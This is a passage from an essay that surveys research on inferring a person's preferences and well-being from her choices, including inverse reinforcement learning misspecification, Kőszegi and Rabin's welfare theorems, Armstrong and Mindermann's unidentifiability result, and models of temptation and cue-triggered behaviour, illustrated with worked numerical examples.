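*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a learner who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour and has unlimited data on a person who takes each available action at least some of the time. The learner is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the actions the person takes most often are the ones that are truly best for her. The exact probabilities don't matter. On quiet evenings the woman meets this condition because she usually walks, but after a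 notification she usually chooses the feed, and the guarantee fails.

With a weaker craving, the model would still identify the best action but could rank the others wrongly. Suppose the notification adds only 0.5, giving the feed a pull of 1.5, and she also has a book she enjoys at 1.3. The walk still comes first, but the model ranks the feed above the book. If rain rules out the walk, an assistant using the model will open the feed, though she would have enjoyed the book more. Skalse and Abate prove that for the whole ranking of policies to be right, she must really be Boltzmann-rational, and the learner may be mistaken only about β. A model that assumes she always chooses the best action is not robust to any misspecification.

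In these results, any change of order counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that even a tiny difference between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction can produce an error close to 1. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one.

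A woman who walks on 51% of evenings behaves almost exactly like one who walks on 49%, but the fitted model assigns them opposite preferences. If the first woman's choices are reliable, she is close to indifferent and loses little when an assistant guesses her preference wrong. But if her choices are erratic, with a β near zero, she could still care a great deal whether she walks, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

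The same paper shows that, because of reward shaping, a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error. Suppose the learner assumes no discounting and returns a reward function that gives the driver an extra 10,000 for arriving at the bakery and takes away 10,000 when she leaves. The two cancel in his model. But if she really discounts by 1% between arriving and leaving, the stop appears to be worth an extra 100. Skalse and Abate find a similar problem when the learner is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

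These are worst cases. A learner who excluded such enormous rewards would be safer, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the learner would have to be sure that the true reward was still among them. The discount factor is a real concern for cravings, because Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong appetite or sensitisation may shorten how far ahead an animal looks as well as raise κ. The learner would then have both the pull and the discount factor wrong.

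Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the model expects and whose inferred reward is badly wrong. But to do it they had to alter her behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. They go on to prove that, under a condition on how behaviour responds to reward,

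$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared error in the reward, where *θ\** denotes the true parameters and a tilde marks the inferred ones. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far her real behaviour *π\** departs from what the model would predict from the true rewards. The constant *c* comes from the condition, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never leads a person to stop choosing it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward in simulations with several biases, and in a lunar-landing game with a bias estimated from real players.

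The notification example is consistent with this result. After a notification, the divergence is 0.83 and the squared error in the difference between feed and walk is 3², or 9. If the notification added only 0.3, the divergence would be about 0.01 and the squared error 0.09. Better models therefore give better estimates. But the bound guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right, and a model that leaves out the notification is far off when the notification raises the probability of choosing the feed from 27% to 88%.

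Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error as the distance between parameters. A fit that put the feed 5 below the walk would have been off by 4, but an assistant using it would still have suggested a walk. The fit that ignored notifications put the feed 0.30 above the walk, which is off by only 1.3, but an assistant using it would open the feed every evening.

More recent work tries to avoid assuming a model of the person. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on examples of behaviour whose reward is already known, so that it learns how the two are related, including when people make mistakes. In principle, such a system could learn that a burst of scrolling after a notification signals very little enjoyment. But its training data would have to include evenings like the woman's, labelled with how much the person enjoyed them. If those labels came from people's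 choices, the system would learn to estimate the pull of the feed, just as the Boltzmann-rational model does.

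## Why more choice data does not close the gap

A researcher who doubts his estimate of what someone enjoys can collect more data. He could remove some of the uncertainty by watching the woman with the phone for years, in several cities, and letting her choose which apps to install. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can place a person in environments of his choosing and watch her act optimally in each. With enough environments, he can rule out all reward functions except trivial variants of the one she acts on, such as the same rewards on a different scale.

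However, that result assumes that she always acts optimally and that her rewards don't depend on which options she has. Without those assumptions, some ambiguities remain no matter how much choice data we collect.

### A theorem about perfectly rational people

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person is perfectly rational and ask what her choices reveal about her happiness. They write *c(X)* for the option she chooses from menu *X*, and *h(x|X)* for how happy she is when she takes option *x* from that menu. Her happiness when she faces the menu is therefore

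$$H(X)=h(c(X)\mid X)$$

Rationality means that she always chooses the option with the highest *h* on the menu. Economists traditionally also assume that *h(x|X)* is the same for every menu containing *x*. Kőszegi and Rabin drop this assumption and prove that for any collection of menus, any record of her choices from them, and any single menu *Z* in the collection, there is a happiness function under which all her choices were rational and *Z* makes her happier than any other menu.

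The proof is short. Give the option she chose from each menu a happiness of 1 and every other option 0, which makes all her choices rational. Now add 10 to every option on menu *Z*. The order of the options within *Z* hasn't changed, so she would still choose the same one, and the other menus are unaffected. But her happiness is now 11 when she faces *Z* and 1 when she faces anything else. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, write the same step as

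$$\tilde U(X,x)=U(X,x)+W(X)$$

where *U* is any utility function that fits her choices and *W* is any function of the menu. Since *W* never changes what she chooses, her choices contain no information about it.

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with an absurd case. Suppose a woman's happiness is 3 if a painful early death is her only option, 2 if she can choose between death and cake and chooses cake, and 1 if she can choose and chooses death. She always chooses cake when she can, yet she would be happiest if death were her only option. Her choices are consistent with these happiness levels, so we need common sense to conclude that no real person has them.

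### Why choices between menus do not help

Letting people choose their menus doesn't get round the theorem, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the options are. They can be menus, or menus of menus. Suppose an economist wants to find out whether a woman would be happier without sweets in the house, so he offers her one cupboard containing only apples and another containing apples and sweets. The two cupboards are themselves a menu, so the same proof applies.

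The offer might also fail for a psychological reason. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without access to sweets but would feel weak and humiliated if she locked them away herself, so she keeps them whenever anyone asks her to choose. Someone who likes sweets and never feels tempted against her better judgement would make the same choice, but would be worse off without them.

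Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation avoids the problem by assuming that how a person feels about a menu doesn't depend on which other menus she could have had. Kőszegi and Rabin show that this assumption excludes a simple kind of person, who cares only about which final outcomes she could have brought about and which one she did. For her, choosing the cupboard of apples and then eating an apple is the same as taking an apple when sweets are within reach, because she turned down sweets either way. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if two people of this kind make the same choices from every simple menu, they also make the same choices in any more complicated procedure, so a more elaborate experiment can't tell them apart.

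Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky give the example of autonomy. Someone who decides to give up some of her options exercises autonomy in doing so, so we can't infer from her decision how she would feel if a government took the same options away.

### One function for behaviour and another for well-being

The formula for the man who split a prize out of guilt is a special case of a construction by Kőszegi and Rabin. In the general version, *f* and *g* can be any two functions that assign a number to each division of money between a person and someone else. Her happiness is the *f* of the division she chooses, minus a penalty for any amount by which its *g* falls short of the highest available. A positive constant *θ* sets the size of the penalty.

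In experiments by Gary Charness and Rabin, most people preferred an allocation of \$11 for themselves and \$25 for a stranger, written (\$11, \$25), to (\$10, \$10). An economist might conclude that people don't mind ending up with less than someone else. But suppose that *g* is the total amount of money, and *f* is the woman's own money minus half of any amount by which the stranger is ahead. If *θ* is 1, her happiness when both allocations are available is

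$$(\$11,\$25):\; 4-0=4 \qquad\qquad (\$10,\$10):\; 10-(36-20)=-6$$

She chooses (\$11, \$25), and her happiness is 4. If the experimenter had simply given each of them \$10, she would have passed up nothing better, and her happiness would have been 10.

Suppose another woman has the same *g*, but her *f* is the total amount of money. She makes the same choice, which gives her a happiness of 36. Her happiness would fall to 20 if (\$10, \$10) were imposed on her. As *θ* increases without limit, *g* alone determines what each woman chooses from every menu. Neither ever incurs the penalty, because both always choose what *g* ranks highest, so *f* alone determines how happy they are. Since *f* can be any function, their behaviour provides no information about it.

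Offering the first woman a menu containing only (\$10, \$10) wouldn't reveal her envy. This is because she would still be turning down (\$11, \$25) by taking it, and her happiness would be −6.

A 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues offers some evidence that people do feel this way. Respondents said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other party received more, even when their own share was the same. Kőszegi and Rabin say that papers such as Rabin's own with Charness implicitly treat real choices as more reliable than reports of hypothetical satisfaction, and they consider this unwarranted. The survey and the experiment could both be right if people dislike being behind but would feel worse about denying someone else \$15 to avoid it.

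Kőszegi and Rabin note a similar problem with feelings about news. Some people would be pleased to learn that a film star had checked into a drug clinic, and others would be sorry. An economist who offered to tell someone whether the star had checked in might learn whether she prefers certainty to doubt. He couldn't learn which answer she hopes for, because she can choose whether to find out but not what is true.

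### Are the missing assumptions harmless?

Kőszegi and Rabin think that inferring well-being from choices works well in many cases, and that the extra assumptions it requires are often so minimal and reasonable that there is little reason to worry about them. But they object that economists often present conclusions about welfare as if they followed from choices alone. They argue that once economists admit they always rely on psychological assumptions too, they should be more willing to check those assumptions against other evidence, such as data on happiness.

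Bernheim and colleagues (revised 2025) found that the assumptions can fail in ordinary decisions about money. In an online experiment, participants divided money between themselves and a partner in some rounds, while a computer assigned the division in others. The researchers estimated well-being from participants' choices and the feelings they expected each outcome to produce, such as guilt. Participants were better off with a given division when the computer assigned it without revealing the alternative than when they chose it themselves, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. An analysis based only on choices would therefore exaggerate how much participants prefer to be assigned an equal division. In some cases, they would prefer to be assigned the unequal one.

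The experiment also tested a common way of measuring how people feel about a decision, which is to let them opt out. Dividing the money and leaving were each less attractive when the other was also an option. In a related survey, people expected to feel worse about deliberately avoiding a request for charity than about missing one because of circumstances.

These results are evidence that menus affect well-being in practice, at least when people feel responsible for someone else. But the results rely on expected feelings, which are a kind of predicted utility, and people sometimes predict their feelings badly. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the menu matters much in minor choices, such as between tea and coffee.

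### A theorem about people who may not be rational

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem still lets us infer that a perfectly rational woman who takes cake instead of an apple is happier taking the cake from that menu than she would have been taking the apple. But someone with a craving may not be rational in this sense. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is.

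An observer with the best possible data knows the environment and a person's whole policy, so he can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer. He wants to explain her policy *π* as the result of a planner *p* applied to a reward function *R* with values between −1 and 1. An explanation fits if *p(R)* = *π*.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that for every policy *π* and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into *π*. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*. The second is that for every planner and every policy it can produce, there is a reward function that leads it to that policy. This is true by definition, because a planner can produce a policy only if some reward function leads to it. So her behaviour rules out some planners but no reward functions.

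Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how opposite rewards can lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Even if she called knowing Bob's cards, an observer would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows in order to infer which reward she has.

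They also construct three explanations that fit any policy whatever, which they call degenerate. Suppose, to simplify the earlier example, that the woman always opens the feed after a notification and always goes for a walk when none arrives. The degenerate explanations of her evenings are:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** She follows this routine whatever the rewards are, and nothing matters to her.
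- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for what she actually does each evening and 0 for anything else, so she is perfectly rational and always gets what she wants.
- **An anti-greedy planner with a penalty for whatever she does.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for what she actually does and 0 for anything else, so she always does what she wants least.

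A more natural explanation is that she prefers walking but the notification overrides her preference. Armstrong and Mindermann can describe this with a planner that is rational on quiet evenings and ignores her rewards after a notification. But a planner that is always rational fits her behaviour equally well if the reward function makes the feed more rewarding whenever the phone buzzes. They raise the same worry about manipulative advertising, where a system may influence what people buy and then infer from their purchases that they like the product.

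### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that didn't know the woman's rewards might try to act cautiously, so that it could never serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how far caution can help. The regret of a policy is the difference between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. For any policy *π* that the assistant follows,

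$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

The right side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half that maximum.

This follows from comparing a reward function *R* with its negative. Under *R*, the assistant's regret is the best possible total reward minus the total it earns. Under −*R*, every total changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the assistant's regret is its total under *R* minus the worst total under *R*. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals under *R*, whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference.

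Suppose the assistant must arrange either a walk or an evening on the feed, one of which is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1. If it always picks the walk, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever is worth more, and no other strategy can guarantee less. This is a worst case over all reward functions. An assistant that could rule out the strangest ones might do much better, but Theorem 1 shows that her behaviour can't rule them out.

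### Why simplicity does not select the right explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether choosing the simplest explanation would help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

The degenerate explanations are close to the simplest that fit the person's policy. Any program that produces a fitting planner and reward function can also produce the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the rewards, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate explanations can all be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each of these additions takes 100 bits. Then every explanation that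 fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and a degenerate one takes about 1,000,100.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function. If *p* and *R* fit the woman's behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding two minus signs to the correct account of her evenings would produce an account in which she dislikes walking as much as she really enjoys it.

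These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right explanation has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. They also find that counting a program's running time toward its complexity doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

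Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

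This part of the argument is weaker, because it shows that a reasonable explanation must be long, but people's behaviour is so complicated that any explanation of it must be long. If the brain really does work by combining something like desires with something like a biased planner, describing the desires and the planner could be the shortest way to describe what a person does. Even then, the degenerate explanations and the one with reversed signs would be almost as short, and a change of programming language could make one of them the shortest.

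### Assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think their result makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, they argue, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they determine which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They want researchers to state such assumptions explicitly, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let researchers infer the rest.

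An observer who knows how someone plans can learn more from her choices if she is irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases in a small grid containing a hole and two possible sources of reward. A rational person always went round the hole towards the larger reward, so her route didn't show whether the smaller one was worth anything. A short-sighted person's route did, because she went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth something. All but one of the biases tested in the grid could make the inferred rewards more accurate than those inferred from a rational person's choices. But the observer in these simulations knew which bias the person had. If he had taken the short-sighted person for a rational one, he would have overestimated the smaller reward.

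### What each theorem takes away

Suppose the woman opens the feed after a notification when she could have gone for a walk. If she is rational in Kőszegi and Rabin's sense, she is happier on the feed than she would have been walking with the feed available. But she might have been even happier on a walk if someone had taken her phone away. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that, without an assumption about her rationality, we can't draw even the first conclusion, because she might open the feed even though she would have enjoyed the walk more.

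An economist who assumes that a person is rational therefore solves most of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem but none of Kőszegi and Rabin's. To solve theirs, he has to assume that menus don't affect her well-being. That assumption alone would leave the planner unknown, so he needs both to rank situations by how happy they make her. "Rational" must also mean that she maximises her happiness. If it means only that she pursues her aims consistently, her choices show how she ranks those aims.

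Kőszegi and Rabin add that nobody observes how happy a person would have been with the option she rejected. An economist can therefore describe any apparent mistake as a rational choice by someone with unusual feelings. If a gambler bets on tails after three heads in a row, the economist can say that he wrongly thinks tails is due, or that he enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the mistaken belief because it predicts what he will do in new situations, whereas the economist has to invent the unusual pleasure afterwards to fit each case. Most people would probably agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that program length is a poor measure of what makes the mistaken-belief explanation better.

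### Liking as reward shaping

Dayan's theory of what liking is for suggests another reason why choices might fail to reveal it. An animal needs nutrients, but its gut takes a long time to assess a meal, and by then the animal has done many other things. This makes it hard to learn which action led to the food. Taste provides an immediate estimate of the food's long-run value. Dayan suggests that "liking" is this estimate, which the gut can later correct, and that "wanting" ultimately follows the gut's assessment.

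He models this with reward shaping, which changes the rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. The animal learns from a prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it now has reason to expect:

$$\delta_t=r_{s_t}+[\phi_{s_{t+1}}-\phi_{s_t}]+V_{s_{t+1}}-V_{s_t}$$

Here *r* is the nutritional reward, *V* is the learned value of each state, and *φ* is the estimate that taste provides. The bracketed term is the liking. It is positive when something delicious enters the mouth, and the same amount is subtracted by the time the gut detects the food's nutritional value. Dayan compares it to a loan. It speeds up learning but adds nothing to the total reward.

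Dayan simulated an animal learning about three flavours. One was very sweet but had no nutritional value, one was nutritious but not sweet, and one was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious. The animal quickly came to value the very sweet flavour, but that value then fell to zero. The value of the nutritious flavour rose slowly and ended up highest. The moderate flavour reached its correct value quickly because its sweetness accurately predicted its nutritional value.

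If Dayan's theory is right, an animal's optimal choices do not show how much it enjoys each food, though Dayan does not draw this conclusion himself. Suppose two rats have the same nutritional needs, but one loves sweetness and the other is indifferent to it. Once both have finished learning, they value every food by its nutrition and make the same choices. An observer could correctly assume that the rats act optimally and that menus don't matter, and still be unable to tell which one enjoys sugar more. Watching them in other environments would help only if, in some of those environments, the value that taste initially adds to a food were not later cancelled out, for example because taste continued to raise the food's value after the gut had detected its nutrients.

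This conclusion applies only after learning has finished. Early on, the rat that loves sweetness should be quicker to favour the sweet, empty flavour, so an observer who watched from the first meal and had a model of how the rat learns might be able to estimate its liking. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning don't have such a model. Ramachandran and Amir's, for example, assumes that a person's policy stays the same. People keep meeting new foods, places and apps, so much of their behaviour may never settle. Liking could also have a lasting effect if it determined what an animal tries. Dayan notes that an animal that comes to dislike a food after an unrelated illness may not eat enough of it to discover that the food was harmless.

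The theory is still a hypothesis. Dayan calls his simulation extremely simplified, and to his knowledge nobody has run the corresponding experiment with three flavours. Some evidence fits the theory. One study found that sugar and a calorie-free sweetener released the same amount of dopamine in part of the brain's reward system, as they should if taste provides an early estimate. But the theory is most developed for food. Dayan extends it to the pleasure of looking at pictures, where he says it is less clear how an equivalent of wanting would work.

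If other accounts of pleasure are right, behaviour contains more evidence of it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues that how pleasant people find something is normally very closely related to how willing they are to work for it. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* tested several theories of what makes people feel good or bad when they receive a reward. The best fit was a combination in which feelings depended on the reward itself, whether it was better than expected, and how it compared with what might have happened instead. If the reward itself affects how people feel, an observer can learn something about their feelings even from settled behaviour. But the comparison with what might have happened creates the difficulty that Kőszegi and Rabin describe, because the same reward can feel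 better or worse depending on the alternatives.

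## Models that separate choosing from benefit using choices alone

An observer who assumes that a person is rational apart from random slips will count her cravings as benefits. Economists and computer scientists have therefore tried more realistic assumptions, such as that she misjudges the odds, gives in to temptations that are close, or loses control when she meets a cue. Models built on these assumptions separate the influences on her choices and treat only some of them as reflecting what benefits her. This requires a way to tell the influences apart and a reason for deciding which ones reflect her benefit.

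### A gambler's fruit bets

Kőszegi and Rabin show how a mistake in one kind of choice can help reveal a preference in another. Suppose a woman bets on coin flips. Before seeing any flips, she prefers a bet that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails to one that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails. She still chooses the bet with the larger total when heads and tails are swapped in both bets, so she has no special liking for heads. But after three heads in a row, she switches to the bet that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails.

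Economists usually suppose that a person maximises the value of each outcome times its probability. In this model the probabilities are the ones she believes, which may be wrong:

$$\sum_s \hat P(s)\,u(x_s)$$

Here *x_s* is what she gets if *s* happens, *u* is its value to her, and the hat marks her own belief. Let *t* be the probability she gives to tails after three heads. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her switch implies that

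$$85(1-t)+120t \;>\; 120(1-t)+90t$$

so *t* is more than about 0.54. She thinks that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If an apple is worth *a* to her and an orange *o*, then

$$4a(1-t)+4o\,t \;>\; 5o(1-t)+5a\,t$$

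An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair would set *t* to ½ and conclude that four of each fruit are better for her than five, so fruit must on balance be bad for her. But if her money bets imply that *t* is 0.7, an orange must be worth at least 1.8 times as much to her as an apple. She accepts less fruit because she thinks she will probably get the oranges.

In this model, the woman's good is the value of what she receives. The observer can separate that value from her beliefs by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, and that her beliefs are the same whether she bets for fruit or for money.

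The method can also show which situations are better for her. After three heads on one coin, she takes a bet worth \$102.50 on average when one worth \$105 is available. If she could bet only on a fresh coin, with one prize in each bet a dollar lower, she would take a bet worth \$104.50. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that she might still choose the first coin over the fresh one, because its prizes are larger and she thinks she can predict it.

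The model can represent any gap between choice and benefit that comes from a false belief about the world. An economist could offer the man with the two toasters a bet, at poor odds, that the left one is safe. If he took the bet, and avoided shocks whenever he knew about them, his choices would show that using the left toaster was a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a similar approach for people who trade shares too often. Their trading may be a mistake if they believe they can outsmart the market, but otherwise they may simply enjoy it.

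### Temptation on the way to lunch

Someone who knows all the facts can still abandon her own plans. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulate people walking through a grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut shop. The algorithm is not given a person's preferences or biases, so it models many possible people. They differ in what they value, which places they believe are open, how reliably they choose, and whether and how steeply they discount delayed rewards. The algorithm then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each possible person, given the observed route.

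For a person who discounts, the expected utility of taking action *a* in state *s*, at a delay of *d* steps from now, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where *U* is the utility of the action itself, *k* is how strongly she discounts delay, and the last term covers everything she expects to happen afterwards. She chooses among actions by the usual Boltzmann formula. This kind of discounting, called hyperbolic, makes a reward much more attractive as it gets close.

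To see how it works, take some invented numbers. A donut is worth 10 when she arrives at the shop and −8 one step later. Lunch at the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. With *k* = 1, a woman who is three steps from the donut shop and five from the cafe values them at

$$\text{donut: } \frac{10}{4}-\frac{8}{5}=0.9 \qquad\qquad \text{cafe: } \frac{2}{6}+\frac{6}{7}\approx 1.2$$

so she sets off for the cafe. If her route takes her past the donut shop, then at its door the donut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, only about 2.2. She goes in.

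Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she fails to predict her own future choices and sophisticated if she predicts them correctly. In their example, Alice is naive. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and ends up with a donut. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

This model defines a person's good as her utility before discounting, which is 2 for the donut and 8 for the cafe in the example with invented numbers. The algorithm can therefore infer that someone prefers the place she visits less often. Evans and colleagues gave it three walks by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and took the long way round to the cafe on the third. It put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59. A model that didn't allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts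 and could explain the detour only as a random error.

They then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought that she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree. In another experiment, 120 participants saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier walks that suggested the person liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Different participants without this background more often suggested that the person liked one donut shop better than the other, or didn't know which places were open.

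These experiments test whether the algorithm reasons as people do, not whether either is right about what is good for Alice. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for further work.

The algorithm can separate utility from temptation only if it is given an assumed shape for the discounting and a range of plausible values for each unknown. Evans and colleagues also have to assume that the discounting is a bias and not part of what Alice values. An economist could just as well treat the far-sighted plan as the mistake, as Bernheim's example of the two cakes showed. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an AI adviser might help people by correcting such inconsistencies, but the adviser would first have to decide which of the two plans to correct.

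Alice's route has another explanation. Kőszegi and Rabin note that someone who wrongly expects to resist temptation can behave exactly like someone who knows she may give in but hates restricting herself. Alice may have seen the donut shop on the map and refused to walk three extra streets just to avoid it.

### Donuts and kale

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives one person two reward functions, one for the fast, automatic system 1 and one for the slow, deliberate system 2. In the paper's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a healthier but less tasty kale smoothie. The system 1 reward *r₁* is 1 for the donut and 0 for the smoothie. The system 2 reward *r₂* is −1 for the donut and 1 for the smoothie, because it reflects the diet.

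Overriding an impulse takes effort, which Peysakhovich calls the cognitive control cost. The dieter chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$V(a)=r_2(a)-\psi\,[\,r_1(a^*)-r_1(a)\,]$$

where *a\** is the action with the highest system 1 reward and *ψ* sets how costly self-control is. The donut scores −1 and the kale 1 − *ψ*, so she chooses the kale if *ψ* is at most 2.

If she orders today what she will eat tomorrow, both rewards shrink, but *r₁* shrinks more. Suppose the discount rates are 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. She then orders kale for tomorrow if *ψ* is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with *ψ* = 3 eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

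This difference between today and tomorrow lets an observer separate the two rewards. In any single choice, *r₁(a\*)* is the same whatever she picks, so only the sum *r₂* + *ψr₁* matters. If *ψ* is 5, the sum is 4 for the donut and 1 for the kale. A person with no inner conflict who valued the snacks at 4 and 1 would make the same choice.

The donut is ahead by 3 for today but by only −2 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.6 = 1.02 for tomorrow. An observer who can measure both differences and knows both discount rates can solve for the two parts and find that *r₂* is 2 lower for the donut than for the kale. If he wrongly believed that the discount rate for system 1 was 0.8, he would conclude that *r₂* is about 7 lower.

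Peysakhovich simulated a naive and a sophisticated dieter in a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, using the discount rates above and a *ψ* of 5. For the naive dieter, he calculated the control cost at each step as if she would follow her impulses from then on. Approaching the donut without eating it therefore has a high control cost, and she stays far away from it. For the sophisticated dieter, he took her later self-control into account, and she passes one step away from the donut. Dieters who start close to the donut eat it.

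He generated 50 walks from every square that didn't contain a snack, fitted several models to them, and repeated the whole procedure 16 times. He gave every model the true discount rates.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a rational person, inferred that both versions of the dieter liked donuts. Under that assumption, nothing else could explain why people who started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this result would bring the dieter a donut when she would rather have nothing, by the standard of *r₂*.

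When Peysakhovich fitted the correct two-system model to each version, it recovered a liking for donuts only in system 1. He also fitted the sophisticated model to the naive dieter's walks, and it still ranked the snacks correctly. But the naive model, fitted to the sophisticated dieter's walks, made the same mistake as the rational model. So an observer who knows that there are two systems can still infer the wrong preferences if he misjudges how they interact.

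The model represents a conflict between impulses and considered aims. Peysakhovich says that it identifies what is good for a person, provided we assume that system 2's utility is her true utility. That utility doesn't measure pleasure. It can be higher for the snack she enjoys less, because the delicious donut's taste counts only in *r₁*. But *r₁* doesn't measure pleasure either, because it would be just as high for a dieter who craved donuts and no longer liked them.

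The method counts as good whatever still influences a person's choices when the outcome is far in the future. The woman who took the \$140,000 job might have been attracted to the salary months in advance, without any impulse, and then enjoyed her weeks less. The method would still include her attraction to the salary in *r₂*.

### Cues that take over

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that addicts understand this sensitivity and try to manage it. According to *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of their article, a cue can put a person into a "hot" mode in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. Otherwise he is in a "cold" mode and chooses according to his preferences.

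In its simplest form, the probability that he takes the drug after a cue is

$$P(\text{use}\mid\text{cue})=h+(1-h)\,c$$

where *h* is the probability that the cue puts him into the hot mode and *c* is the probability that he would take the drug in the cold mode.

The same formula can describe the woman with the phone. She opened the feed on 27% of quiet evenings and on 88% of evenings with a notification. If no quiet evening is hot, *c* is 0.27 and *h* must be about 0.84. An observer who set aside the hot evenings and estimated her preferences from the cold ones would correctly place the feed 1 below the walk, rather than 2 above it as the Boltzmann-rational model did.

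The improvement comes from assuming that the notification changes how she decides but not how good the feed is. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an early version of the theory, likewise assumes that drug cues affect how the brain represents a decision without changing the underlying preferences. This assumption would be wrong for the salt-deprived rats, because their liking for salt rose along with their wanting.

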